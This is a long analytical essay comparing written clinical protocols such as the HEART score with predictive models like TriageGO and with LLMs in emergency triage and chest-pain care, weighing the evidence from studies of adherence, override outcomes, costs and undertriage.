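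Experiments give clearer evidence because participants are not trying to fill beds or bill for care, and they clearly show that individual judgment matters when payment is constant. The dermatology physicians described earlier were much more likely to switch to the LLM's right answer when a citation seemed to support it. The radiologists who gave an AI's predictions too little weight were not protecting their income by doing so.

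These experiments cannot show how much it matters in a hospital with admission targets, where the penalty for disagreeing may influence clinicians much more than any doubt about the software. To find out, an employer would have to vary the pressure on clinicians while keeping the tool the same. Penda could have done this by sending rankings to a random half of the clinicians who had AI Consult, then comparing how often each half followed good and bad warnings.

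## The case for trusting written protocols more than algorithms

People who hold this view object to advice that the person acting on it can't inspect. They don't object to formulas in general, since a triage scale is a kind of formula, as were the rules in Meehl's review. A nurse can learn a protocol in an afternoon and still use it when the computers are down. A physician who thinks a cutoff is wrong can ask the committee that wrote it to change it. If a patient sues, the hospital can show the court what the rule was and whether staff followed it. Two patients with the same findings also get the same answer under a rule, whoever is on duty.

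The case against written protocols is that any rule simple enough to fit on a card discards information, because it sorts measurements into a few bands and treats everyone in a band alike. A predictive model can use the exact values and the way they combine, so its supporters expect it to do better with unusual patients, for whom the rule may not have been designed. That is plausible, but unusual patients are also rare in the data a model learns from. The argument about equal treatment doesn't favor protocols over every algorithm, because a conventional predictive model also returns the same answer for the same inputs.

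### One patient with chest pain

Suppose a 58-year-old man arrives at an emergency department two hours after his chest began to feel tight. He smokes and has high blood pressure. His ECG is normal. His level of troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, is just within the normal range.

Many emergency physicians would use the HEART score, which dates from 2008 and is named for its five items: history, ECG, age, risk factors and troponin. Each item adds 0, 1 or 2 points. *ChatGPT provides inconsistent risk-stratification of patients with atraumatic chest pain* (Heston and Lewis, 2024) gives the cutoffs.

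| Item | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points | This patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | Slightly suspicious | Moderately suspicious | Highly suspicious | 1 |
| ECG | Normal | Non-specific changes | Significant shift in the ST segment, a possible sign of poor blood supply | 0 |
| Age | Under 45 | 45 to 64 | 65 or over | 1 |
| Risk factors | None | One or two | Three or more | 1 |
| Troponin | Normal | Up to three times the limit | More than three times the limit | 0 |

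His total is 3, the highest score that still counts as low risk. Physicians can often send such patients home without further heart tests. A score of 4 to 6 is moderate risk and 7 to 10 is high.

The physician can check every point and see which item is the weakest. His age is a fact, but "moderately suspicious" is her impression of his story, and a colleague who found it highly suspicious would score him 4, which would move him out of the low-risk group. *Elevated Major Adverse Cardiac Event (MACE) Risk With a HEART Score* reports that in some studies up to 3.3% of patients with a score of exactly 3 later had a serious event, above the 2% that physicians generally accept. The subjective history item is one possible reason.

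Because the rule is public, other researchers could find this weakness and try to repair it. *Scoring systems for the triage and assessment of short-term cardiovascular risk* describes how Mahler and colleagues turned the score into the HEART Pathway. They replaced the general impression of the history with a list of set questions, added a second troponin test at three hours, and stopped classing anyone with known coronary disease as low-risk. In a 2015 trial they randomly assigned 282 patients to the pathway or to usual care. The pathway group had fewer stress tests and shorter stays, and none of its low-risk patients had a serious heart problem within 30 days. But there were only about 66 of these low-risk patients, so the true rate of such problems could still be around 4%.

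The score is also wasteful. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Cost Savings from Emergency Department Chest Pain Patient Evaluation* reports that it has a pooled sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of about 50%. If 50 of 1,000 patients would have a serious event, the score would place 48 of them above the low-risk group, along with 475 patients who would not have one. Many of those 475 would stay for tests, and a more precise tool could spare some of them the wait.

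FAST-NSTEMI is one candidate. Champetier, Lopez-Ayala and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning for diagnosing non-ST-segment elevation myocardial infarction*, built it to detect heart attacks that lack the most obvious ECG sign. It uses the man's exact troponin level, his age and sex, the time since the pain began, his ECG and a blood measure of kidney function. The program consists of many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the ones before it. Each tree contributes a number, and the program adds the numbers up to get the log-odds of a heart attack. If the total for this man were −3.2 (an invented figure), his probability would be:

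1 / (1 + e^3.2) ≈ 4%

The program then compares the probability with two thresholds, one for ruling out a heart attack and one for ruling it in. If the probability falls between them, the patient waits for a second blood test, and a second model accounts for how fast his troponin is changing.

Troponin takes a while to rise and this patient came in early, but the HEART score gives him zero points for a normal troponin whether his pain began two hours ago or yesterday. The model, though, leaves out his smoking and how he describes the pain, which the score counts. Much of the model's advantage comes from using numbers where the score uses bands. The model also estimates whether he is having a heart attack now, while the HEART score estimates his risk of death, a heart attack or a procedure on his heart arteries over the next several weeks, so they could disagree about him without either being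 wrong.

His physician can check the model's inputs and look up how well its probabilities matched the diagnoses of earlier patients. Champetier and colleagues also published the models, so other researchers can test them on their own patients, which they can't do with most commercial tools. But the physician still can't work through the trees by hand to see how the model reached its result.

Champetier and colleagues compared the FAST-NSTEMI model with a European protocol that uses troponin tests on arrival and an hour later. They tried both on patients at a German hospital whose data had not been used to build the model. With only the first blood test, the model ruled a heart attack in or out for 32.1% of patients and the protocol for 14.9%, with comparable safety. The second test narrowed the gap to 77.1% versus 72.8%. They acknowledge that the comparison may favor the model, since they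 had tuned its thresholds. They also excluded patients on dialysis, whose troponin is hard to interpret, although a model is supposed to help with such unusual patients.

An LLM would return a few paragraphs about the man, with possible diagnoses, perhaps a HEART score, and probably a suggestion to repeat the troponin. This output is the easiest to read but in some ways the hardest to check. The physician can compare the stated facts with the chart and recalculate any score, but the LLM's reasons are also generated text and may not describe how it reached the answer.

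An LLM may also give different answers when asked about the same patient again. Heston and Lewis described 10,000 simulated patients to ChatGPT-4 using the five HEART items, and asked it to rate their risk in five separate sessions. Its ratings tracked the HEART score closely on average but differed from it in 48% of cases, and it weighted the items differently from one session to the next. These differences aren't arithmetic errors, because Heston and Lewis had asked for its own rating of risk, not for the HEART points. *Large Language Models in Cardiology* summarizes a study by Safranek and colleagues in which ChatGPT-4 put patients in the correct HEART risk group in every run. Both results come from old models and are little evidence of how often current ones go wrong. Still, they fit the reasonable expectation that an LLM will be more consistent when someone gives it a rule to apply than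 when it has to make up its own.

### How often clinicians follow protocols

Protocols look less impressive in use. Five emergency departments in Edmonton, Canada, introduced a chest-pain protocol in 2020. The hospitals made a video, held training sessions and printed the recommendation alongside the test result. In *Adherence to Accelerated Diagnostic Protocol for Chest Pain in Five Emergency Departments*, Hill, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that physicians followed the protocol for 35.9% of the 5,065 patients who needed further action under it.

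Physicians followed the protocol for 91.6% of patients with a very high troponin, who needed a cardiologist or a bed. They followed it less often for patients in the uncertain range, who were supposed to have a second blood test. When the first result was between 20 and 99 units, 75.4% of patients got appropriate care under the protocol, but only 6.6% did when it was between 4 and 19. The laboratory's ordinary upper limit of normal was 18, so many physicians seem to have seen a normal result and stopped there, although the protocol required a second test. Hill and colleagues suggest that physicians misread the protocol or felt comfortable with one test, and that crowding may have contributed. Patients whose care departed from the protocol left almost four hours sooner.

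Adherence to the protocol fell over time. Men also had 67% higher odds than women of receiving care that followed it, after adjustment for age, illness and troponin level. A protocol that treats similar patients alike on paper may not do so in practice when physicians choose whether to follow it.

Counting how often physicians override a score misses those who never calculate it. In *Clinical Care Delivery in Chest Pain Patients Without an Acute Coronary Syndrome*, physicians had recorded a HEART score for only 84 of 342 patients. The recorded scores agreed well with those the researchers calculated from the charts.

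Sepsis bundles have a better record, at least where the law requires them. A bundle is a short list of steps, such as taking blood cultures and giving antibiotics, that staff must finish within a set time. New York State made hospitals adopt sepsis protocols in 2013. *Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis* (Seymour, Gesten and colleagues, 2017) found that 82.5% of 49,331 patients received the three-hour bundle on time. But this figure leaves out the worst failures, because the study included only patients who received the whole bundle within 12 hours.

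InterQual and MCG, the best-known commercial admission criteria in the United States, list the findings and treatments that justify a hospital stay for each condition. A nurse reviewer at the hospital or the insurer compares the patient's record with the list and passes doubtful cases to a physician. These criteria are written protocols, but their owners license them for a fee, and a patient may have trouble reading the rule applied to her case. The electronic version of the HEART Pathway is also proprietary. Since 2024, Medicare has required Medicare Advantage plans to follow Medicare's coverage rules. The plans may use other criteria only where those rules are incomplete, and only if the public can see the criteria.

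Physicians' agreement with commercial criteria is poor evidence of trust, because the insurer may refuse to pay for a patient who doesn't meet them. A physician can also write her note so that the patient meets them. Similarly, a physician who has already decided to admit someone can rate the history as highly suspicious on the HEART score and never appear to override it.

### Whether departures from the rules help patients

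If physicians depart from a protocol because they have relevant information it leaves out, doing so should improve their patients' outcomes. The largest recent test of this with the HEART score, *Hospital Admission Despite Low-Risk History, Electrocardiogram, Age, Risk factors, and Troponin (HEART)* (Wang, Chou and colleagues, 2026), followed 33,392 patients with low-risk scores at six emergency departments in Texas. Physicians admitted 2,101 of them anyway, an override rate of 6.3%.

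| Within 30 days | Admitted despite a low score (2,101) | Sent home (31,291) |
|---|---|---|
| Death from any cause | 10 (0.48%) | 20 (0.06%) |
| Heart attack | 1 (0.05%) | 11 (0.04%) |
| Procedure to open or bypass a heart artery | 29 (1.38%) | 49 (0.16%) |
| Any of these | 40 (1.90%) | 80 (0.26%) |

The admitted patients had about seven times the rate of serious events, and roughly five times the odds after adjustment for their scores and some other illnesses. Wang and colleagues conclude that physicians' judgment adds information to the score, and it probably does. Some of that information was obvious, though. Of 21 patients who had the maximum two points for troponin but a total score below 4, physicians admitted 19. A very high troponin is obviously alarming even when the other items are reassuring, and a better rule would account for that.

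The size of the gap is less trustworthy. Nearly three-quarters of the events among admitted patients were procedures, and admitted patients are more likely to have the tests that lead to procedures. Heart attacks were about equally rare in both groups. The deaths could have had any cause, and the researchers may have missed some events among people who went home and fell ill elsewhere.

A deeper problem is that nobody knows what would have happened to the admitted patients if they had gone home. The study can show that physicians picked out people at higher risk, but not that admitting them helped, and 98% of them had no event. It also doesn't cover physicians who sent patients home despite a high score, though *Rural and socioeconomic differences in the effectiveness of the HEART Pathway* counts that as a departure from the protocol too.

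Supporters of protocols would see the uneven pattern of overrides as evidence for their case. After adjustment for patients' scores and test results, the odds of an override at one hospital were a fifth of those at another. The odds were also 25% lower for Black patients and 30% lower for Hispanic patients than for white patients. It isn't clear which patients were better off, since an unnecessary admission doesn't help a patient. But measured differences in illness don't explain why their treatment differed.

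*Fixing Misallocation with Guidelines* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2020) examined the use of blood thinners for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. The researchers used data from randomized trials to estimate which kinds of patient gain most from the drugs, then checked whether physicians who departed from the guideline were choosing those patients, and found that mostly they were not. They concluded that stricter adherence would prevent more strokes than making more physicians aware of the guideline. Their method can only detect reasons that show up in the trial data, so a physician who withheld the drug because a patient kept falling over might appear to have made a mistake.

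*Understanding Doctor Decision Making* (Currie and MacLeod, 2020), a study of drug treatment for depression, found more room for discretion. Patients of skilled physicians did better when those physicians used a wider range of drugs, except where their choices violated loose professional guidelines. That seems about right as a model for other decisions. Depression guidelines rule out a few bad options and leave several reasonable ones, and skill helps in choosing among those. In the Edmonton protocol, by contrast, the disputed step was a second blood test, and it's hard to think what special knowledge would have justified skipping it for more than nine in ten of the patients with a first result between 4 and 19.

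Even so, the harm from skipping the second test is uncertain. Of the patients in that range who had only one test, 4.5% had serious heart problems, compared with 1.7% of patients whom the protocol classed as low-risk. Hill and colleagues call it unsafe to treat the two groups alike. But people with a slightly raised troponin are at higher risk to begin with, and a second test would not have removed all of that risk.

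### What clinicians say they trust

Surveys suggest that clinicians want AI to have many of the qualities that protocols are supposed to have. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 emergency and intensive care clinicians at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta in early 2025. All rated transparency as important or very important, and 79% agreed that understanding how an AI produces its output increases their trust. Three-quarters said they would trust AI advice about a stable patient on a ward, but only 44% said they would trust it for a critically ill patient or an emergency patient without a diagnosis.

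The researchers also interviewed 11 clinicians and showed them pairs of mock alerts. Ten preferred an alert that let them opt in to the recommendation, and seven preferred a full explanation with a link to the evidence. Eight preferred the version that didn't mention AI. This is hard to reconcile with the demand for transparency, although some said they were just tired of the term. The pairs differed in several features at once, so the preferences can't be attributed to any one of them. Several of the researchers also work on a trial of the system that inspired the alerts.

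Five of the physicians and other prescribers talked through an imaginary case of septic shock. They saw little use for AI in steps that a protocol already covers, such as the first dose of fluid, but were more open to it for later decisions with no standard answer. Five people are too few to settle the question, but this division of labor is reasonable. Their view also complicates the survey result, because those later decisions involve the kind of patients for whom most respondents said they trusted AI less.

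None of this is evidence of what clinicians do. The clinicians at Emory wanted alerts they could opt in to, but Penda's clinicians often skipped an opt-in tool when they had one. The Emory clinicians also wanted links to evidence, but citations sometimes misled the dermatology physicians described earlier. Researchers could test whether clinicians trust a guideline more than an algorithm by giving them identical advice, randomly labeled as coming from one or the other, and measuring how often they switched to it when it was right and when it was wrong.

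### Software that applies a protocol

Hospitals can combine protocols and algorithms, so they don't always have to choose between them. One way is to use them in turn. In *First-line risk stratification with machine learning models facilitates rapid triage*, a study of past patients in Taiwan, a model using routine blood tests, together with the one-hour troponin protocol, ruled a heart attack in or out for 85.3% of patients within an hour. Another way is to include judgment in the rule. *Performance of a simplified HEART score and HEART-GP score* describes a version for family doctors that includes the doctor's own sense of alarm as an item. Recording this lets researchers check later whether it was useful.

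A third option is for an LLM to look up the relevant part of a guideline before answering. *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) tests a system that retrieves sections of Hong Kong's triage guidelines along with similar cases from 3,000 past patients. The test used 236 past visits to one hospital, with the agreed opinion of senior triage nurses as the answer key. The LLM alone chose the right triage level in 54.2% of cases. With the guidelines and past cases, it chose correctly in 80.2% and overestimated urgency for far fewer patients.

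When they tried each source separately, the guidelines helped most with the most critical patients, while past cases helped most in the two middle categories, which contain most of the patients. A written rule can describe an emergency that everyone should recognize well enough, but it is much less help in deciding whether an elderly man with a vague stomach ache can wait two hours. The system did better with examples in those middle categories. But the examples included the triage levels that nurses at the same hospital had chosen, so part of the gain may come from copying local habits. Nobody used the system on patients who were waiting for care.

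AIFYA, a Kenyan tool that runs on a tablet, combines an LLM with the national protocols for newborn care. Each recommendation links to the page of the protocol it relies on, and staff must accept, change or reject it before continuing. *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* (Kuria, Kamau and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff used the tool for about 550 newborns over ten months (532 in the detailed results). Specialists reviewed 118 of its recommendations and judged 75% correct, 15% partly correct and 10% incorrect, meaning potentially unsafe or contrary to the guidelines.

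The citations had fewer errors than the recommendations. Reviewers judged that 113 of the 118 citations supported the recommendation, but twelve recommendations were incorrect. Even if all five unsupportive citations belonged to incorrect recommendations, at least seven incorrect recommendations had a citation that reviewers judged to support them.

For these errors, the link to a protocol made the advice seem more reliable than it was. The links are still useful, because a nurse can open one and read the rule for herself, which she can't do with an unexplained score, and a supervisor can use it to trace a mistake. It is unknown how often staff followed the wrong advice. AIFYA logged each time they accepted or rejected its advice, but the evaluation didn't examine whether they followed the recommendations that specialists reviewed. In a survey of 33 staff, 30 called the tool useful, and about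 half named over-dependence as their main concern about AI.

Most of the disagreements in a set of 40 complex dosing cases involved adjusting doses by weight for extremely premature babies. Even when the protocol is clear and the LLM cites the right page, the dose on the screen can be wrong for a baby who weighs 800 grams, and the nurse has to redo the calculation to catch the error. Ordinary software can do this calculation more reliably than a nurse or an LLM. Kuria and colleagues responded to the errors by improving the tool's dose calculations and safety checks.

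## Does triage software improve on the nurse's judgment?

The Emergency Severity Index is a written protocol, but it leaves much of the grading to the nurse. Vital signs are the only objective data in it, according to ACEP Now's *data driven approach yields new approach for emergency department triage* (2023). To separate level 3 from levels 4 and 5, the nurse has to guess which tests and treatments a physician will order. Software trained on many past visits might well predict those orders better than the nurse.

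Researchers have seldom tested whether patients benefit when nurses follow the software. They have mostly measured things that are easier to count, such as how well a model predicts admissions, how long patients stay and how much the hospital earns.

### How TriageGO arrives at a level

For the 74-year-old woman with a fever and a cough, the predictive model TriageGO would use her complaint, vital signs and background to estimate three probabilities. Its algorithms are specific to each hospital, so she might get different estimates at another one.

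Suppose the model estimates her chance of dying in hospital or needing intensive care at 4%, her chance of emergency surgery at 0.5% and her chance of admission at 44%. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The thresholds for level 2 are 8% for death or intensive care and 5% for surgery. She is below both, so the software uses only her chance of admission. Patients below 5% are level 5, those from 5% to 25% are level 4 and those above 25% are level 3, so it recommends level 3.

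The thresholds can matter as much as the model. If the hospital raised the cutoff for level 3 from 25% to 35%, every patient between those two figures would move to level 4, even though nobody had learned anything new about them. A rise in the number of level 4 patients is therefore not by itself a sign of better judgment.

The software bases its plain-language reasons on Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the factors that contributed to it. Suppose the average patient has a 20% chance of admission and the model uses only age and heart rate. Knowing only the woman's age raises the estimate to 32%, knowing only her heart rate raises it to 26%, and knowing both raises it to 44%. Age adds 12 points if it is added first and 18 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 15. Heart rate adds 6 or 12, for an average of 9. Together they account for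 the full 24-point increase from 20% to 44%.

An explanation like this could help the nurse catch a typing error, such as a heart rate of 204 when she measured 104. It is less useful for judging whether the recommendation is right. *Real-World Implementation and Evaluation of AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support in Emergency Medicine* (Saleem, Zare Bidoki and colleagues, 2026) warns that such explanations identify which inputs moved the estimate, and in which direction, but not how the model related them. It also cites a study of 12 emergency departments in which less experienced clinicians had more difficulty interpreting model output.

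The nurse makes the final choice. If the woman were too breathless to finish a sentence, the nurse could see that and choose level 2, whereas the model would receive only her breathing rate and oxygen saturation.

### Before and after in three emergency departments

The main study of TriageGO in use covered 174,648 visits to three emergency departments in one American health system. It compared the 180 days before each department introduced the tool with the 180 days after. Taylor, Chmura and colleagues published the study in *NEJM AI* in 2025, and Levin and colleagues repeat its main results in their economic analysis.

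| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1 and 2 (by subtraction) | 22,769 (27.3%) | 22,721 (24.9%) |
| Level 3 | 40,701 (48.8%) | 36,223 (39.7%) |
| Levels 4 and 5 | 19,934 (23.9%) | 32,300 (35.4%) |
| Median stay in the department | 311 minutes | 292 minutes |

The researchers attribute 15.6 of the 19 minutes to the tool, after adjusting for other differences between the periods. A plausible mechanism is that patients with minor injuries go home sooner when they are assigned level 4 instead of level 3, because they can use the fast track rather than wait, possibly for hours, for a bed they don't need. Moving them also shortens the queue for everyone still at level 3.

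But nobody randomly assigned the tool, and the departments graded 7,840 more visits in the second period, while the number at levels 1 and 2 hardly changed. The tool may have moved many patients to less urgent levels, or most of the extra patients may have had minor problems. If nurses would have graded all 7,840 extra visits as level 4 or 5 without the tool, the share at those levels would still have risen from 23.9% to 30.4%, which is more than half of the reported increase. Patients with minor problems also tend to leave sooner, so the median stay would have fallen too.

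An influx of mild cases can't be the whole explanation, because it wouldn't reduce the number of patients at level 3, which fell by 4,478 even as the departments got busier. Average revenue per visit also rose slightly, from $1,698 to $1,722, when milder cases should have lowered it (unless prices went up). So it is fairly likely that the tool changed how nurses graded patients, but less certain how much it shortened patients' stays.

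The timing adds to the doubt. The three departments introduced the tool at different times between May 2021 and April 2023. For one that started on May 19, 2021, the "before" period would include the pandemic winter of 2020–21, when many Americans were avoiding hospitals. Comparing 180 days with the next 180 also means comparing seasons with different illnesses. The staggered starts help somewhat, because a single event is less likely to explain a change in all three departments, and researchers can compare a department that has the tool with one that doesn't have it yet. But with only three departments, a new fast-track area or a new manager in one of them could greatly affect the result.

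### Undertriage, agreement and race

The tool's most obvious danger is undertriage, giving patients a less urgent level than they need. The departments put 12,366 more patients at levels 4 and 5 after they introduced it. If one in a thousand of those had a dangerous illness that the nurse would otherwise have treated as more urgent, that would be about 12 people. That is far too few to affect the median stay, or probably even the death rate, of a department with 90,000 visits, so good average results give little reassurance about undertriage.

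A hospital can look for undertriage directly by counting the patients at levels 4 and 5 who later died or needed intensive care. Counting those who were later admitted is less fair to nurses, because the tool predicts admission, while nurses using the Emergency Severity Index predict something else. The tool has an advantage if researchers define the correct level by the outcomes it predicts.

Comparing nurses who often agree with the tool with those who seldom do can also mislead. If the nurses who agree more often are better at identifying seriously ill patients, that may be because they follow the advice. But a nurse who is usually right will usually agree with an accurate model even if she never looks at the screen. Comparing each nurse with her own earlier record removes differences in skill that were there all along. This can still mislead, because nurses decide for themselves how far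 to follow the tool. New nurses, for example, might rely on it most and would have improved quickly anyway.

Software could reduce racial differences in triage or preserve them. Levin and colleagues don't list race among TriageGO's inputs, so two patients of different races with the same complaint, vital signs and history should get the same recommendation, even if a nurse would unknowingly grade them differently. But a patient who has rarely been able to see a doctor will have fewer medical problems on record, so the model may underestimate how sick he is. Pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen saturation through the skin, also tend to read too high in patients with dark skin.

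A model trained to predict admission learns from physicians' past decisions. In the Texas study of the HEART score, physicians were less likely to admit Black and Hispanic patients with low scores than similar white patients. To check whether a triage tool is fair, a hospital should therefore compare undertriage in each group using outcomes that depend as little as possible on a physician's choice. Finding the same share of each group at level 3 wouldn't show that the tool is fair, because the groups may not be equally ill when they arrive.

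### What the hospitals earned

The economic analysis by Levin and colleagues excludes patients who left before a physician decided where they should go. Without those patients, visits rose 9.6%, from 81,464 to 89,259, and the hospitals' emergency revenue rose $15.4 million, from $138.3 million to $153.7 million. Operating margin (revenue minus costs) rose by either $12.6 million or $0.9 million, depending on how the researchers counted costs.

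| | Hospital's view of costs | Cost-per-visit view |
|---|---|---|
| Extra revenue | $15.4 million | $15.4 million |
| Extra costs | $2.9 million | $14.5 million |
| Extra margin | $12.6 million | $0.9 million |
| Highest price per visit at which a tool that makes the department 5% more efficient breaks even | $66.02 | $4.69 |

The hospital's view uses the cost shares given earlier, so only about a fifth of costs increase when more patients come. The cost-per-visit view assumes that total costs rise in proportion to revenue, so the margin stays at 5.8%, which is $0.9 million of the $15.4 million in revenue. Researchers measured the revenue but not the costs in either column. They also assumed the original margin, based on national figures that they adjusted for the patients' insurance and admission rates.

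For a hospital deciding whether to buy the tool next year, its own view of costs is probably more accurate, because it wouldn't hire a new night team for a few more patients. Over a longer period, a department that takes 9.6% more patients every year may need more nurses, and the extra visits would then no longer be cheap. Neither margin includes the price of the software, so the analysis gives break-even prices.

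More seriously, both calculations count all the extra visits as an effect of the tool. Levin and colleagues assume that the total hours of care in a full department stay the same, so shorter stays make room for more patients. By that reasoning, shortening the median stay from 311 minutes to 295.4 would make room for about 4,300 more visits (5.3%), but the departments had 7,795 more. Medians are a crude guide to total hours, but something other than the tool probably accounts for many of the extra visits and the revenue from them. Levin and colleagues acknowledge that any remaining confounding in the clinical study would also affect their estimates.

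The benefit is much smaller where there is no queue of extra patients. If a 5% gain in efficiency lets a hospital cut overtime and agency staff by 5%, the tool breaks even at $8 a visit. Without those cuts, it saves no money.

Three of the eight authors, Levin, Steinhart and Hinson, work for Danaher, whose group sells TriageGO, and a fourth works for Radiometer, another Danaher company. Hinson was also an author of the clinical study. To their credit, the authors have published their economic model so that other hospitals can enter their own figures. But a hospital that uses it still has to decide how much of its growth to attribute to the software, and an independent group would be better placed to estimate that.

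### Nurses against a model at Mount Sinai

In a more direct comparison at the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, more than 500 nurses at seven hospitals predicted at triage whether patients would be admitted. The researchers compared their predictions with those of a machine-learning model trained on more than a million earlier visits, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*. The study included nearly 50,000 visits over two months.

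The nurses correctly predicted whether a patient would be admitted 81.6% of the time and the model 85.4%, according to a summary by the medical reference service epocrates. The nurses identified 64.8% of the patients whom physicians later admitted, and the model identified 70.8%. The nurses were right about 85.7% of the patients who were not admitted. The nurses' figures imply that the hospitals admitted about 196 of every 1,000 patients.

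| Per 1,000 patients | Nurses | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Admitted, as predicted | 127 | 139 |
| Admitted, contrary to the prediction | 69 | 57 |
| Not admitted, as predicted | 689 | 715 |
| Not admitted, contrary to the prediction | 115 | 89 |

The model had a real advantage because it did better than the nurses on both kinds of patient. But accuracy is a poor measure here, because a useless program that predicted no admissions would be right 804 times in 1,000, nearly as often as the nurses.

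Adding the nurses' predictions to the model's did not improve accuracy, probably because nurses and the model relied on the same facts in most cases. Nurses may still sometimes have information that the model lacks. Suppose the model gives an 83-year-old man who is breathing fast a 30% chance of admission, and the nurse predicts that he will be admitted. Her prediction adds nothing if she bases it on his age and breathing, which the model has already taken into account, but it adds something new if his daughter has just told her that he has never been this confused.

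A yes-or-no answer also doesn't show how sure the nurse was. Rare cases barely affect overall accuracy, even though they might be the ones where a nurse's judgment matters most. If nurses had noticed something crucial about 50 patients whom the model got wrong, correcting all 50 would have raised its accuracy over 50,000 visits by a tenth of a percentage point.

### Predicting an admission and judging that a patient needs one

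A model trained on past admissions learns what physicians did, including their mistakes. In an extreme case, a model trained on records from Health Management Associates, whose hospitals had admission targets, could have become very accurate at predicting admissions that patients didn't need. A model is also scored as correct if it predicts that a woman will go home and a physician then sends her home with an unrecognized heart attack.

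Some admissions also have little to do with how urgently a patient needs care. A hospital may admit a frail man with a minor infection because nobody can look after him at home. He may safely wait longer for a physician than a young woman with a severe allergic reaction who will go home the same evening. This is a reason to be careful with TriageGO's use of admission to choose among levels 3, 4 and 5. Its use of death and intensive care for levels 1 and 2 is easier to defend, although sending someone to intensive care is also a physician's decision.

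Predictions of admission are useful for planning because a manager finding beds for the evening needs to know how many patients physicians will admit, whether or not every admission is wise. At Mount Sinai, the model could give her a better estimate than the nurses could. But if staff start reserving a bed for everyone the model flags, physicians may find it easier to admit those patients, which would raise the model's accuracy even if it were no better at predicting how ill patients are.

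### LLMs compared with nurses and physicians

LLMs don't need training on a hospital's own admissions, and they can read a triage note as the nurse wrote it. Many studies have tested them on triage, but the models are usually old by the time the results appear. In a study from Vilnius, nurses did better than ChatGPT, but the version tested was 3.5, which dates from 2022, so the study is poor evidence about what a hospital could buy in late 2026.

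*Emergency Department Packed to the Gills?* (Berthold, 2024) describes a test in which researchers at the University of California San Francisco gave GPT-4 notes from pairs of past patients and asked which patient was more urgent. GPT-4 chose correctly in 88% of 500 pairs and a physician did so in 86%, a difference of 10 pairs that could easily be chance. More importantly, the correct answer was the patient a nurse had originally rated more urgent on the Emergency Severity Index, so the test can show that GPT-4 usually agrees with nurses but not that it is better than they are.

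*Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?* (Aygun, Imdat and Dalgic, 2026) used a physician's opinion as the standard instead. In spring 2025, nurses at a hospital in Istanbul assigned triage levels to 1,505 children, and pediatric specialists did the same without seeing the nurses' levels. The researchers then gave written details of each child to the May 2024 version of ChatGPT 4o and to Grok 3, which xAI released in early 2025.

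| | Nurses | ChatGPT 4o | Grok 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same level as the physician | 53.1% | 76.1% | 47.0% |
| Less urgent than the physician's level | 34.5% | 14.8% | 16.6% |
| More urgent than the physician's level | 12.4% | 9.1% | 36.3% |
| Identified among the 129 most urgent children | 48 | 107 | 126 |

Grok 3 found nearly all the most urgent children, but only 126 of the roughly 340 it put in that group (about 37%) belonged there. In a department with only a few free beds, urgent children could wait behind children it had wrongly put in that group. ChatGPT 4o looks much better than the nurses in every row of the table, and the gap in the last row is large enough to take seriously.

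The comparison still favors the LLMs in some ways. Someone else had already questioned the parents, measured the vital signs and written a tidy summary in English, which is a large part of triage, while the nurses graded children as they arrived. The standard was one physician's opinion of each child, and the researchers didn't check how often two physicians would agree. The study excluded children who came by ambulance or with injuries, and it included no children at level 1.

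Aygun and colleagues conclude that AI should support nurses and not replace them, partly because nurses recognized urgent illness more often in children who also had a chronic disease (59.5%) than in those who did not (28.3%). But even the higher figure is below ChatGPT's overall rate of 82.9%, so this result is not a strong reason to keep nurses in charge of triage, although there are good reasons to do so.

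LLMs have done worse when researchers asked them what to do with a patient. *Evaluating the use of large language models to provide clinical recommendations* (Williams, Miao and Kornblith, 2024) tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo, both from 2023 or earlier, on decisions in the emergency department. Resident physicians did better overall, although GPT-4-turbo did well at predicting the need for antibiotics. HCPLive (2024) reported that the models had high sensitivity but low specificity. They often recommended care that patients didn't need, which could quickly overcrowd a department if staff followed the advice.

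A newer model, OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model o1, did better at diagnosis in a study published in *Science* in April 2026. The study used records from 76 patients at an emergency department in Boston. With only the information available at triage, o1 gave the exact or nearly exact diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 50% to 55% for physicians, according to Black Enterprise's *Emergency Room Study Reveals AI Outperformed Doctors*. With more information, its accuracy rose to 82%, only slightly better than the physicians'.

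This is impressive, because the records were as messy as real ones usually are. But the study had only 76 patients, and the gap at triage comes to about 9 to 13 of them. The model also worked only from text, while a physician can look at the patient and listen to their breathing. And a correct diagnosis isn't the same as a correct triage level, since a nurse who can't tell a heart attack from a blood clot in the lung can still see that the patient should go first. David Reich, the chief clinical officer of Mount Sinai, said in KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* (2026) that the open question is how to introduce such a model in ways that improve care.

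### SHAKED and the physicians who stopped using it

Few studies have followed these tools in live use. Saleem and colleagues reviewed research up to February 2025 on AI in emergency departments and found 20 studies that had evaluated a tool. Only eight did so live or prospectively, and seven relied entirely on old records. Hong, Crowder and colleagues reviewed software for nurse triage in *AI-enabled decision support systems for patient triage* and called its effect on clinical outcomes "poorly defined."

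One of the first evaluations of LLMs in live emergency care appeared in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. It tested SHAKED, a system that the Rambam hospital in Haifa, Israel, built on several LLMs for its own emergency departments. SHAKED gathers a patient's history and results, suggests diagnoses and treatments, and can send an alert when a patient who seemed fairly well at triage may get worse. Its main users are physicians, so the evaluation tests advice throughout the visit more than triage itself.

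*Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress* (Yesil, 2026) compares two parallel units that treated 1,138 patients in total over four weeks. Physicians in one unit could use SHAKED, while those in the other worked without it. Expert reviewers judged 99 of 100 sampled outputs clinically appropriate, but patients stayed 4.9 hours in both units. Consultations were 9.4 minutes shorter with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance.

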